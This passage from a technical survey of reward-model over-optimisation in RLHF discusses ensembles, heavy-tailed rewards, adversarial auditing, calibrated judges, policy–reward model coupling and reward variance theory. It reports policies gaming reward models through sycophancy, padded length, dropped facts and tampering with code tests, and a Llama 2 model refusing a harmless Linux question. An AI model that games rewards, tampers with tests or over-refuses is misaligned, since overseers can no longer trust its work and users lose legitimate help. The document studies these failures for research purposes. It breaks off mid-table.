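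Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the trained policies' outputs with the human data. In that data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant answers were in list format. After RL against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were in list format. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. On a third task, where the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids errors by giving less information. All the ensemble's members rewarded these changes, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem.

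Averaging reward models reduces an error that only some of them make, but not one they all share. In the exact solution for the KL-penalised policy, overrating an answer by δ multiplies its odds relative to correctly scored answers by exp(ηδ). Suppose one of five models overrates an answer by 1 and the others score it correctly. The average is then too high by 0.2, and at η = 10 the unwanted factor falls from about 22,000 for the faulty model alone to 7.4 for the average. If all five overrate the answer by 1, the factor stays at about 22,000, and adding more models with the same error would not change it.

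The same holds for random errors. If each model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent of the other models' errors, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation to 0.45, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.1. If half of the error variance is common to all the models, averaging five reduces it only to 0.77, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.71.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a general version for bounded rewards. Suppose a developer draws n reward models independently from some distribution, for example by retraining with new seeds, and optimises a policy against their average. As n grows, the policy's expected true reward approaches that of a policy optimised against the mean of the whole distribution, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The policy converges on the ideal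 one if that mean equals the true reward, and otherwise on one optimised for the error the reward models share.

Training ensemble members with different random seeds cannot correct a fault in the comparisons, and it does little about answers far from the training data. RL moves the policy away from the boundary between good and bad answers. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near that boundary, but that further away all members extend the same trend and can all be wrong together.

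### When a KL penalty cannot limit the damage

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy out of such regions. Whether it can do so depends partly on how often the reference policy produces extreme rewards. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a condition under which it fails. Write F̄(x) for the probability that an answer from the reference policy earns a reward above x. The distribution of rewards is *heavy-tailed* if

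$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\bar F(x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0$$

which means that high rewards become rarer more slowly than under any exponential decay. Kwa and colleagues prove that if this distribution is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, then for every target M and every ε > 0 there is a policy whose mean reward exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the reference policy is below ε.

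The construction makes answers with rewards above some threshold x more common and keeps the relative probabilities of all other answers the same. If the new policy gives such high-reward answers with probability p = 10/x, they contribute at least 10 to its mean reward, however high the threshold. The KL divergence is about p log(p/F̄(x)). Under a heavy tail, log(1/F̄(x)) grows more slowly than x. Since p is proportional to 1/x, the KL divergence then approaches zero as x increases. The table compares a heavy tail, F̄(x) = 1/x³, with an exponential one, F̄(x) = e⁻ˣ. At every threshold shown, the mean reward rises by about 15 with the heavy tail and 10 with the exponential one.

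| Threshold x | Share of answers above x under the new policy | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the reward model's scores have a heavy tail, a policy can earn a huge average reward by giving a vastly overrated answer once in 100,000 times, which barely increases the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward has a light tail, any gain in true reward over the reference policy vanishes as the KL divergence goes to zero. The exact solution for the penalised policy also fails when the scores have a heavy tail, because the normalising sum Z(x) is infinite for every η > 0.

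The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the second row of the table, the overrated answers have a probability of one in a trillion under the reference policy, and PPO can only reinforce answers it has sampled. To reach the overrated ones, it would need a path of more common answers, each with a somewhat higher reward than the last. A model with a limited answer length also has finitely many possible answers, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed. The result still matters in practice if rewards follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

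Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and seven billion parameters, and found that their rewards mostly had light tails. The rewards that the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution. For random strings of tokens, one test was ambiguous about whether Starling's rewards had light tails. Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings that Starling overrated. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's answers, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find strings that are easier to exploit.

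Light-tailed errors are reassuring only about this failure. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall instead, so if their reward models' errors were light-tailed, those errors must have depended on the true reward.

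Unbiased errors can depend on quality in this way. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to answers within one standard deviation of the average, and scores all others perfectly. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive errors, and selecting ever higher scores brings the expected true reward back to the overall average.

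Bounding the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but bounded rewards can still mislead, as those in the three-answer example did.

### Using what the final score leaves out

Two methods from 2026 try to make better use of the internal numbers that a reward model reduces to one score. An ordinary reward model multiplies each number by a positive or negative weight and adds up the results. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that first converts the numbers into non-negative factors, then multiplies each factor by a non-negative weight that is the same for all answers. The factors and weights are probability distributions instead of fixed values, and training pulls them towards a prior that keeps most of them near zero. This is meant to ensure that only features which explain many comparisons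 keep their influence.

Duan and colleagues tested this on pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.488 for an ordinary two-billion-parameter reward model and 0.123 for theirs. However, the method uses no separate information about which features are irrelevant, so if length predicts raters' choices as reliably as quality does, the prior gives no reason to discard length.

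They also used an eight-billion-parameter version to train Llama 3.1 8B with PPO. In 50 blind comparisons, human experts preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the original model 31%. This comparison shows that the training improved the policy, but not how much of the gain came from the new design.

*Adversarial reward auditing* leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a second model to recognise undeserved scores. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) first trains a policy, the hacker, to earn high rewards from the reward model. A small classifier, the auditor, takes the reward model's internal activations as input and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good. Its positive examples are answers that raters preferred. Its negative examples are hacker answers that score above the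 preferred answer and differ from the rejected one in an unusual direction. The hacker is also rewarded for evading the auditor, so the two improve together.

The auditor then stays fixed while a fresh policy trains on the reward multiplied by A^γ, where γ is 2 or 3. The rule presupposes positive rewards, because multiplying a negative reward by a small fraction would raise it. Beigi and colleagues tried the method on sycophancy (here, giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), on overlong answers, and on cheating in programming tasks, for instance by tampering with the tests. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B:

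| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness score | Answer length (tokens) | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Ensemble, mean score | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The ensemble removed about half of the sycophancy that PPO had added, but considerably reduced helpfulness. Auditing removed nearly all of the added sycophancy and preserved helpfulness. Among answers with very high rewards, the reward model gave almost the same average score to genuine answers (0.91) and exploits (0.89). The auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21, so the reward model's internal numbers did contain information that distinguished the two.

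A penalty on agreement targets one exploit, whereas an auditor is meant to catch exploits in general. However, when Beigi and colleagues trained an auditor on sycophancy or on length, it was only slightly better than chance at recognising cheating on code. The auditor also learns what a good answer looks like from raters' preferences, which they checked against task-specific measures of quality. Without such a check, raters who prefer flattery would teach the auditor to approve of it. The reward multiplied by the auditor's score is also a fixed proxy that a policy could learn to exploit in a longer run.

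### A reward that stayed close to the truth

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, replace the score with a probability. Their judge, a language model with about 27 billion parameters, receives a mathematics problem and an answer, but not the answer key, and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. They ask the question with the two options in both orders and average the results, because such judges tend to favour one position. They then adjust the probabilities with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models. The aim is *calibration*, which means, for example, that about 80% of the answers that receive a reward of 0.8 should be correct.

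They used this reward to train a policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps of 256 answers each. The training method, GRPO, reinforces answers that score above the average of eight attempts at the same problem. They measured correctness with an answer key that was not used in training. Throughout the run, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of correct answers. With a judge built on the same language model but read in the usual way, from next-token probabilities, it was 0.09 to 0.13 below.

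The policy's accuracy on MATH500, which has 500 test problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with rewards based on the answer key gave 76.9%, and training with random rewards gave 72.8%. The policy had therefore improved at the task, which over-optimisation would have prevented, and not only at scoring well with the reward model.

The result comes from a short run with a single random seed, and 25,600 answers may be too few for hacking to appear. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, which used different models and a different task, the two reward models diverged only after about 150,000 samples. The judge was also about sixteen times larger than the policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor, whose company FuturixAI built the judge, acknowledge that much of the benefit may come from a strong judge teaching a weak policy.

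An average gap can also hide errors, since a few overrated answers may cancel out many slightly underrated ones. The two-parameter adjustment corrects the judge's confidence but doesn't change which of two answers scores higher, so a judge that scored the wrong answer higher before calibration would still do so afterwards.

Mathematics problems suit the method because each has a correct answer, which researchers can use to calibrate the judge and measure the gap. For advice or a summary, they would first have to decide what the probability refers to. If it were the probability that raters approve, even perfect calibration would not close the gap between what raters prefer and what is true. On two benchmarks of preferred and rejected answers, a conventional reward model with eight billion parameters predicted the preferences better than the calibrated judge.

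Calibration also depended on the problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy for 50 steps only on problems it mostly failed, the judge went from underconfident to overconfident: its average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct, a gap of +0.11. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9–10%, which suggests that the overconfidence came from the harder problems rather than from the policy learning to exploit the judge. On programming tasks, only 74% of the answers that the judge's unadjusted readout scored above 0.9 were correct. Adjusting the readout with 100 labelled programming answers reduced the average calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. Repeating this correction as the policy's answers changed would require new labels each time, and the reward would no longer be fixed.

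## Pairing reward models with policies: the 2024 "seamlessness" experiment

Ensembles, auditors and calibrated judges all aim to improve the reward model by itself, and developers usually check a reward model on a fixed set of comparisons. Such a check can mislead if a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy it trains. The argument that it does has two premises:

1. A reward model's errors matter only on answers the policy produces.
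2. Training changes which answers those are, in a direction set by the reward model.

It concludes that neither model can be judged alone.

### What the argument needs

There is a proof of the first premise for a simplified case. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) compare two policies that start out identical. One trains on the true reward, and the other on a proxy that is wrong only about some set of answers. They prove that, up to training time T, the probabilities the two policies give to any group of answers differ by at most ε, provided that the starting policy gives the misjudged set a probability of at most

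$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

Here Δ is the proxy's largest error, and B is the length of the longest vector representing an answer. With Δ = B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the starting probability can be as high as 1 in 7,400 for T = 0.5, but only 1 in 1.1 million for T = 1, so the guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. The theorem also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple class of policies. In the three-answer example, the bad answer began at 2% and eventually took over. It is safer to assume that errors matter on answers the policy is likely to produce at some point during training.

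The premises show that a reward model's accuracy can vary with the policy, but not that it varies enough to support the conclusion. If one reward model trained better policies than another from every starting point, a developer could choose correctly between them by testing with any policy. Judging reward models alone fails only if their ranking changes from one policy to another, or if the usual test ranks them wrongly for the developer's policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, by Wen, Lou and colleagues, distinguishes a reward model's error from *policy regret*, which is how much worse a policy trained on the proxy performs than one trained on the ideal reward. Developers care about the regret, but accuracy on held-out comparisons measures the error.

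"Coupling" can mean three things. The first, which the premises above concern, is where the reward model's errors fall. The second is signal strength, since a reward model could rank a policy's answers correctly but score them so similarly that the policy learns very slowly. The third is shared lineage, since a reward model could work better for policies of its own lineage. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, recommends considering lineage alongside accuracy. A reward model can do well in one of these respects and badly in another, so evidence for one kind of coupling is not evidence for the others.

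### Objective mismatch

Lambert and Calandra (2023) had already described a broader version of the problem, *objective mismatch*, in *The Alignment Ceiling*. The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict how its environment will respond and uses those predictions to choose actions. The most accurate predictor does not always lead to the best actions, because some of its accuracy may concern situations the agent never encounters.

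In RLHF, developers optimise or choose the reward model, the policy and the evaluation separately. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs typically reaches no more than 60–75%, and the evaluation may use benchmarks, human raters or another language model. At each step, developers assume that success at the previous one carries over, and they commonly treat a rising reward as a sign that the policy is improving.

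Lambert and Calandra's examples include a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which just means stopping a program. They attribute this to the reward model overvaluing certain phrases, such as safety warnings, and the policy learning to produce them.

*The Alignment Ceiling* considers whether direct preference optimisation (DPO) solves the problem. DPO ties the reward and the policy together, but developers still have to choose the comparisons and the evaluation, and each part becomes harder to study by itself. The position paper doesn't measure how much of RLHF's trouble comes from mismatch, but it suggests the method of holding one part fixed while varying the others.

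### Ten policies and ten reward models

In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) varied the quality of both the policy and the reward model while keeping the evaluation fixed. All the models came from LLaMA2-7B, and the task was to answer questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They made nine policies by fine-tuning on between 50 and 10,000 example answers, and used the original pretrained model as a tenth. They trained nine reward models on between 50 and 100,000 comparisons, and added a tenth whose output layer was random. They then used PPO to train each policy against each reward model.

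The training comparisons came from the sites' users, not from paid raters. Lu and colleagues followed StackLLaMA, a public recipe that infers the preferred answer from the answers' scores (Hugging Face, *Using LLaMA models with TRL*). *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) gives the formula. An answer with no net upvotes scores −1. Any other answer scores log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted it. Ten upvotes give a score of 3, or 4 if the answer was accepted. Votes are a rough guide to quality, because an early answer has more time to collect them.

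GPT-4 rated the policies' answers to 1,000 test questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Better policies and better reward models generally led to better results after RLHF, until improving either one brought no further gain. Lu and colleagues call this *saturation*.

The researchers first checked whether the models were failing on the questions used for RL, and found they weren't. The policy's answers to those questions were 96% as good as its answers to the fine-tuning questions, and the reward model could distinguish good StackExchange answers from worse ones.

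They then tested the reward model on answers the policies had written. Two fine-tuned policies, ranked first and fifth, each answered 1,000 of the RL questions. Annotators with expertise in computer science picked the better answer in each pair without knowing which policy had written it, and could use search engines to check facts. The best reward model disagreed with them on about 40% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The paper's abstract gives 35%, but an appendix reports a match rate of 60.5%, which supports the higher number.

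RLHF gave better results after Lu and colleagues removed the questions on which the reward model and the annotators disagreed. The improvement was statistically significant, but the method requires human labels for every question.

### The SEAM score

To avoid the labelling, Lu and colleagues devised an automatic score called SEAM. For each prompt *x* they collect a set of answers that are worse than a known good answer *y\**. They multiply the probability of each worse answer under the policy by the amount ε by which the reward model overrates it, and add up the products:

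$$\mathrm{SEAM}(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\epsilon(x,y),\qquad \epsilon(x,y)=\max\{r(x,y)-r(x,y^{*}),\,0\}$$

In the three-answer example, the reward model scores C 0.10 above A, the good answer, and scores B below A, so only C contributes to the seamlessness score. The reference policy gives C with probability 0.02, so the score is 0.002. For the policy at η = 50, which gives C 86% of the time, the score would be 0.086. The reward model is the same in both cases, and the score is 43 times higher because the policy has moved towards the error. The formula captures the coupling argument well, but Lu and colleagues apply it only to the policy before RL, so it would miss an error that becomes likely only during RL.

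They tried three ways of producing 30 worse answers per prompt:

- **SEAM-Contrast** takes good answers to similar but different questions.
- **SEAM-GPT** asks GPT-4 for answers with factual mistakes, misunderstandings, irrelevant material or bad grammar.
- **SEAM-Adv** uses automated attacks, which alter the text of an answer until the reward model overrates it.

A high score is bad by this definition, but Lu and colleagues discard the prompts with the *lowest* scores because they later change the formula. The probability of a whole answer shrinks with its length, so they replace it with the answer's log probability divided by its length. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the scores are now zero or below, and the lowest ones are furthest from zero.

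This still discards the largest errors first when answers are equally likely, but when errors are equally large it discards the *least* likely answers first, which is the opposite of the definition's purpose. The table shows three hypothetical prompts with one overrated answer each. The log-probabilities are the averages Lu and colleagues report for SEAM-GPT (−1.81) and for one of the attacks in SEAM-Adv (−9.32).

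| Overrated answer | Error ε | Log-probability divided by length | Score with length-adjusted probability | Score with logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, small error | 1 | −1.81 | 0.16 | −1.81 |
| Likely, large error | 3 | −1.81 | 0.49 | −5.43 |
| Very unlikely, small error | 1 | −9.32 | 0.0001 | −9.32 |

By the definition, the second prompt is the worst and the third is harmless, but the logarithmic version discards the third first. Taking the exponential of the length-adjusted logarithm, as in the fourth column, would have corrected for length and kept the prompts in the right order. If the released code follows the printed formula, any benefit from the score probably comes from the reward model's errors, not from weighting them by what the policy is likely to produce.

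Lu and colleagues tested the score by removing the 20% of RL prompts that scored lowest and repeating the training with the five best policies and reward models, where saturation had set in. Results improved by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. If the 4.5% is relative to ratings of between 5 and 6 out of 10, the gain is about a quarter of a point. Filtering with SEAM-GPT also eased the saturation, with better models again leading to somewhat better results.

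A second experiment kept the low-scoring prompts and used them to create extra training examples for both the policy and the reward model. This gave a 4% improvement over standard augmentation and worked about as well as creating extra examples for every prompt. Since both models received new data, the experiment can't show which of them needed it.

SEAM-GPT worked best as a filter and SEAM-Adv worst. Lu and colleagues attribute this to how natural the worse answers were, since the policy would almost never write the text that the attacks produced. That fits the premise that only errors on likely answers matter. But SEAM-GPT may also have done well because GPT-4 both wrote its worse answers and graded the final results. Removing prompts on which the reward model prefers GPT-4's deliberately bad answers leaves prompts on which the reward model and GPT-4 are more likely to agree, so some of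 the gain may be better agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people. This can't explain the smaller gain from SEAM-Contrast, which doesn't use GPT-4 to produce answers.

### How much of the disagreement is rater noise

Some of the 40% mismatch would remain even with a perfect reward model, because people disagree with one another. Lu and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed, so the share due to disagreement has to be estimated.

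Suppose each pair has a better answer, and a rater picks the worse one by mistake with probability *e*. Two raters then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². A reward model that picks the better answer with probability *a*, and whose mistakes are independent of the raters', matches a rater with probability a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. Setting this equal to the observed 60.5% gives the reward model's real accuracy for different levels of agreement between raters:

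| Two raters agree | Mismatch with a perfect reward model | Real accuracy implied by a 60.5% match |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 60.5% |
| 80% | 11% | 64% |
| 70% | 18% | 67% |
| 60% | 28% | 73% |

Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed at a rate in the lower half of this range. At 70% agreement, noise alone would produce a mismatch of 18%, nearly half of what Lu and colleagues observed. Experts with search engines may well agree more often, in which case the reward model accounts for more of the mismatch. The calculation is also rough because it treats all pairs as equally hard, whereas raters and reward models tend to err on the same hard pairs.

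A second comparison matters more for coupling. An appendix to *It Takes Two* lists the performance of the policies and reward models at three sizes. Two of its columns appear to be swapped, since the policies have values around 66 and the reward models around 5, although GPT-4 rated policies out of 10 and reward models were scored by percentage accuracy. If the columns are swapped, the 7-billion-parameter reward model was right on 66.1% of held-out StackExchange pairs. It therefore disagreed with users' votes on 34% of pairs written by people, and with the annotators on 39.5% of pairs written by policies. Coupling might explain the difference of between five and six percentage points, but most of the disagreement was already present on answers written by people.

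That difference is probably not due to chance, since the margin of error for 1,000 pairs is about three points either way, but it could have come from comparing more similar answers. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) found that reward models were most accurate when raters considered one answer significantly better, and that both accuracy and agreement between raters fell as the answers became more alike. Two policies fine-tuned from the same base model probably write more similar answers than two StackExchange users do, so accuracy would probably drop a few points even if the reward model had no special trouble with policies' answers. The labels also changed from votes to expert judgements, which could explain some of the difference.

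Lu and colleagues also argue that larger models don't solve the problem. As models grew from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, the reward model's held-out accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.6%, while its match rate with annotators stayed between 60.4% and 60.7%. But with a sample of 1,000 pairs, a similar 1.5-point rise in the match rate could easily have gone undetected.

### Whether the design isolates coupling

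Crossing ten policies with ten reward models is a good way to test whether the best reward model depends on the policy. One would estimate the average contribution of each policy and each reward model, then check whether some combinations differ from what those averages predict by more than repeated runs of the same combination differ from each other. Lu and colleagues instead report the overall trend and the plateau. A plateau can appear even if the best reward model is the same for every policy. LLaMA2-7B may have little room to improve on these questions, or the training, which lasted 200 steps of 32 answers (6,400 in total), may have been too short to benefit from a better reward model.

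Lu and colleagues built the reward models from the fine-tuned policies, and better reward models started from better policies. The reward models therefore differed in starting point as well as in the number of comparisons, and some combinations in the grid paired a reward model with the policy it came from.

Another result suggests plain reward model error. Lu and colleagues compared the prompts that SEAM placed in the lowest 20% for three pairs of models: the best policy and reward model, the third-ranked of each, and the fifth-ranked of each. The lists overlapped by 64–72%, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and the overlap was greater for models closer in rank. If the problem lay mainly in how particular models fit together, the lists should have differed more. Most of the flagged prompts seem to have been hard for all three reward models, though these models were closely related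 and would be expected to share weaknesses.

The human comparison used policies that had not yet been through RL. It is therefore evidence about the first premise of the coupling argument, which concerns errors on the policy's answers, but not about the second, that training moves the policy towards new errors. *It Takes Two* shows that accuracy on held-out pairs can overstate how well a reward model judges a policy's answers, and that removing prompts the reward model judges badly helps. It doesn't show that a reward model that fails with one policy would succeed with another.

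A more controlled test of where errors fall appears in *Chasing the Tail* (2025). It keeps the policy (Qwen3-8B-Base), the reward model's base (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and the source of the labels (GPT-4.1) the same, and changes only whose answers the reward model learns from. The policies trained against the resulting reward models scored as follows, with GPT-4.1 also judging the win rate:

| Reward model trained on | Win rate | HealthBench score |
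|---|---|---|
| The policy's own answers | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

Comparisons of the policy's own answers produced a better reward model than comparisons of answers from Gemini, a stronger model, as the coupling argument predicts. The policy and the reward model came from different families, so shared lineage can't be the reason. However, Gemini's answers were better as well as different, and a reward model may learn less about mistakes from pairs of excellent answers. Training on both kinds of comparison raised the win rate further but left the score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, unchanged. *Chasing the Tail* attributes this to superficial features that sway the judge without improving the answers.

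*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives the clearest sign that held-out accuracy can rank reward models wrongly. Its reward models are language models that read two stories and name the better one. Some give only a verdict, while others reason in writing first. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes served as the gold standard. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard more often than the verdict-only judges did on pairs of stories written by people. But when the judges were used to train policies on stories the policies had just generated, the verdict-only judges produced the better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. With a judge and policy of four billion parameters each, the policy's gold rating peaked at 961 under the verdict-only judge. Under the reasoning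 judge it peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. Some reasoning judges were also more useful partway through their training than at the end, when they were more accurate.

The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, so the experiment doesn't identify the cause of the reversal. The gold model was a verdict-only judge from the same Qwen3 family, trained by the same method as the judges that won, so it may share their errors and score them as quality. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues also did not measure how often each judge was right about the policies' own stories, which would have shown whether the reasoning judges' errors were concentrated in the kinds of stories the policies were learning to write.

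## Why one reward model teaches some policies and not others

Raychev and colleagues could not explain why their less accurate judges had trained better policies. One possible reason is that a reward model can rank answers correctly and still give a policy very little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out when this happens, and so deals with coupling in the sense of signal strength.

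They distinguish two properties of a reward model. *Accuracy* is the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. *Reward variance* measures how far apart the scores of a policy's likely answers are:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here y and y′ are two independent answers from the policy π to the same prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so moving them all closer together without changing their order lowers the variance but leaves accuracy the same. A developer can compute accuracy on any fixed set of pairs, but must choose a policy before computing reward variance.

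### Why low variance slows training

Training methods such as PPO and GRPO estimate the gradient of the expected reward, which is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises it fastest. The gradient is easiest to write down for a *tabular* policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each answer and gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its number. The slope for answer y is then

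$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. Squaring these slopes and adding them up gives at most the reward variance, so the whole gradient is never longer than the variance's square root. If all the likely answers score about the same, no small change to the policy makes much difference, and the objective is nearly flat. A rare answer with a much higher score hardly helps, because its slope is multiplied by its small probability.

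A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't, because the higher derivatives are small too when the variance is low. Their first theorem says that the time t a policy needs to gain a fixed amount of expected reward satisfies

$$t\;\ge\;\frac{C}{\big(\text{average reward variance under the initial policy}\big)^{1/3}}$$

The average is over the training prompts. C depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The bound applies to gains in any reward, including the true one. For tabular policies, a stronger version of the bound replaces the cube root with a square root.

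Suppose a reward model gives policy A's two equally likely answers 0.9 and 0.1, and policy B's two equally likely answers 0.50 and 0.52. The reward variance is 0.16 for A and 0.0001 for B, a ratio of 1,600. The cube root of 1,600 is 11.7, so the minimum time for B is about 12 times as long as for A if C is the same for both.

The actual difference can be larger. For a tabular policy without a KL penalty, raising the probability of the higher-scoring answer from 50% to 80% takes 40 times as long for B, because the gap between its scores is 40 times smaller. With a KL penalty of λ = 0.05, B never reaches 80%, because the exact solution multiplies the odds by exp(0.02/0.05), or about 1.5, which raises the probability only to 60%.

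Even a reward that is always right can have low variance. If a program gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, the variance on a prompt is p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on that prompt. That is 0.25 for a policy that succeeds half the time, about 0.01 for one that succeeds 1% of the time, and zero for one that always fails. *MMR1* (2025) proves that, for a basic policy gradient method, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance. The paper uses this result to choose training prompts.

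### Two consequences for choosing a reward model

The second theorem shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a very inaccurate one. In the proof, the accurate model ranks every answer correctly but keeps all its scores within a narrow range. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a score of 1 and gives all the others much lower scores, in the wrong order. With N possible answers, it ranks at most 2/N of the pairs correctly, which is 0.2% for N = 1,000. Training against the accurate model can take arbitrarily long, while training against the inaccurate one reaches the target in a time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the initial probability of the good answer.

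Multiplying all the rewards by c multiplies their variance by c², but low variance isn't only a matter of scale. Razin and colleagues point out that a reward model can use its full range and still have low variance if it gives high scores only to answers the policy almost never produces.

The third theorem shows that different initial policies can need different reward models. Take two reward models that each give +1 to a different excellent answer and −1 to everything else. If a policy gives the first answer 20% of the time and the second 0.01% of the time, the reward variance is 0.64 under the first reward model and 0.0004 under the second. For a policy with these probabilities swapped, the variances are swapped too. Each reward model trains one policy quickly but can be arbitrarily slow to train the other, even when both policies start with the same expected true reward, so no single ranking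 of the reward models is right for both policies.

All three theorems assume exact gradients and extremely small training steps, while real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. The second and third also assume tabular policies, which learn nothing about one answer from another. Language models generalise between similar answers, which could speed up training or slow it down. The theorems therefore show that these reversals can happen, but not that they are common.

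They also don't apply to best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, however close together its scores are.

### A proxy that beat the true reward

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and used ArmoRM, an open reward model, as the gold reward model. They trained five proxies on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM. The proxies differed in how many of the training prompts had answers from the initial policy rather than from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half the prompts, which preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt.

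They put all the reward models on the same overall scale before training:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
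| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the shrunken version of ArmoRM raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For about the first pass through the training prompts, training on a proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, but with longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and could fall. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

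The scaling of the scores helps to explain how a proxy could win. Each reward model's scores were scaled to a total variance of about 1 across all prompts and answers, so each variance in the table is the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which don't help a policy choose between answers. For ArmoRM, only about a quarter of the variance came from differences between answers to the same prompt.

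After one epoch (half a pass through the prompts), reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in gold reward. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with that gain, 0.94.

These correlations come from only six reward models. The five trained proxies rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's answers, so the effects of the two can't be separated using those five alone. Only the sixth model, an artificial one that gives almost no signal on half the prompts, separates them. In repeats with a one-billion-parameter policy, the correlation between variance and the gold gain was much weaker, between 0.26 and 0.41.

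### Four public reward models and six policies

A second set of experiments used four publicly available reward models, the largest with eight billion parameters, to train policies of about one and three billion parameters. These are the gains in gold reward, averaged over three runs:

| Initial policy | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.108 |
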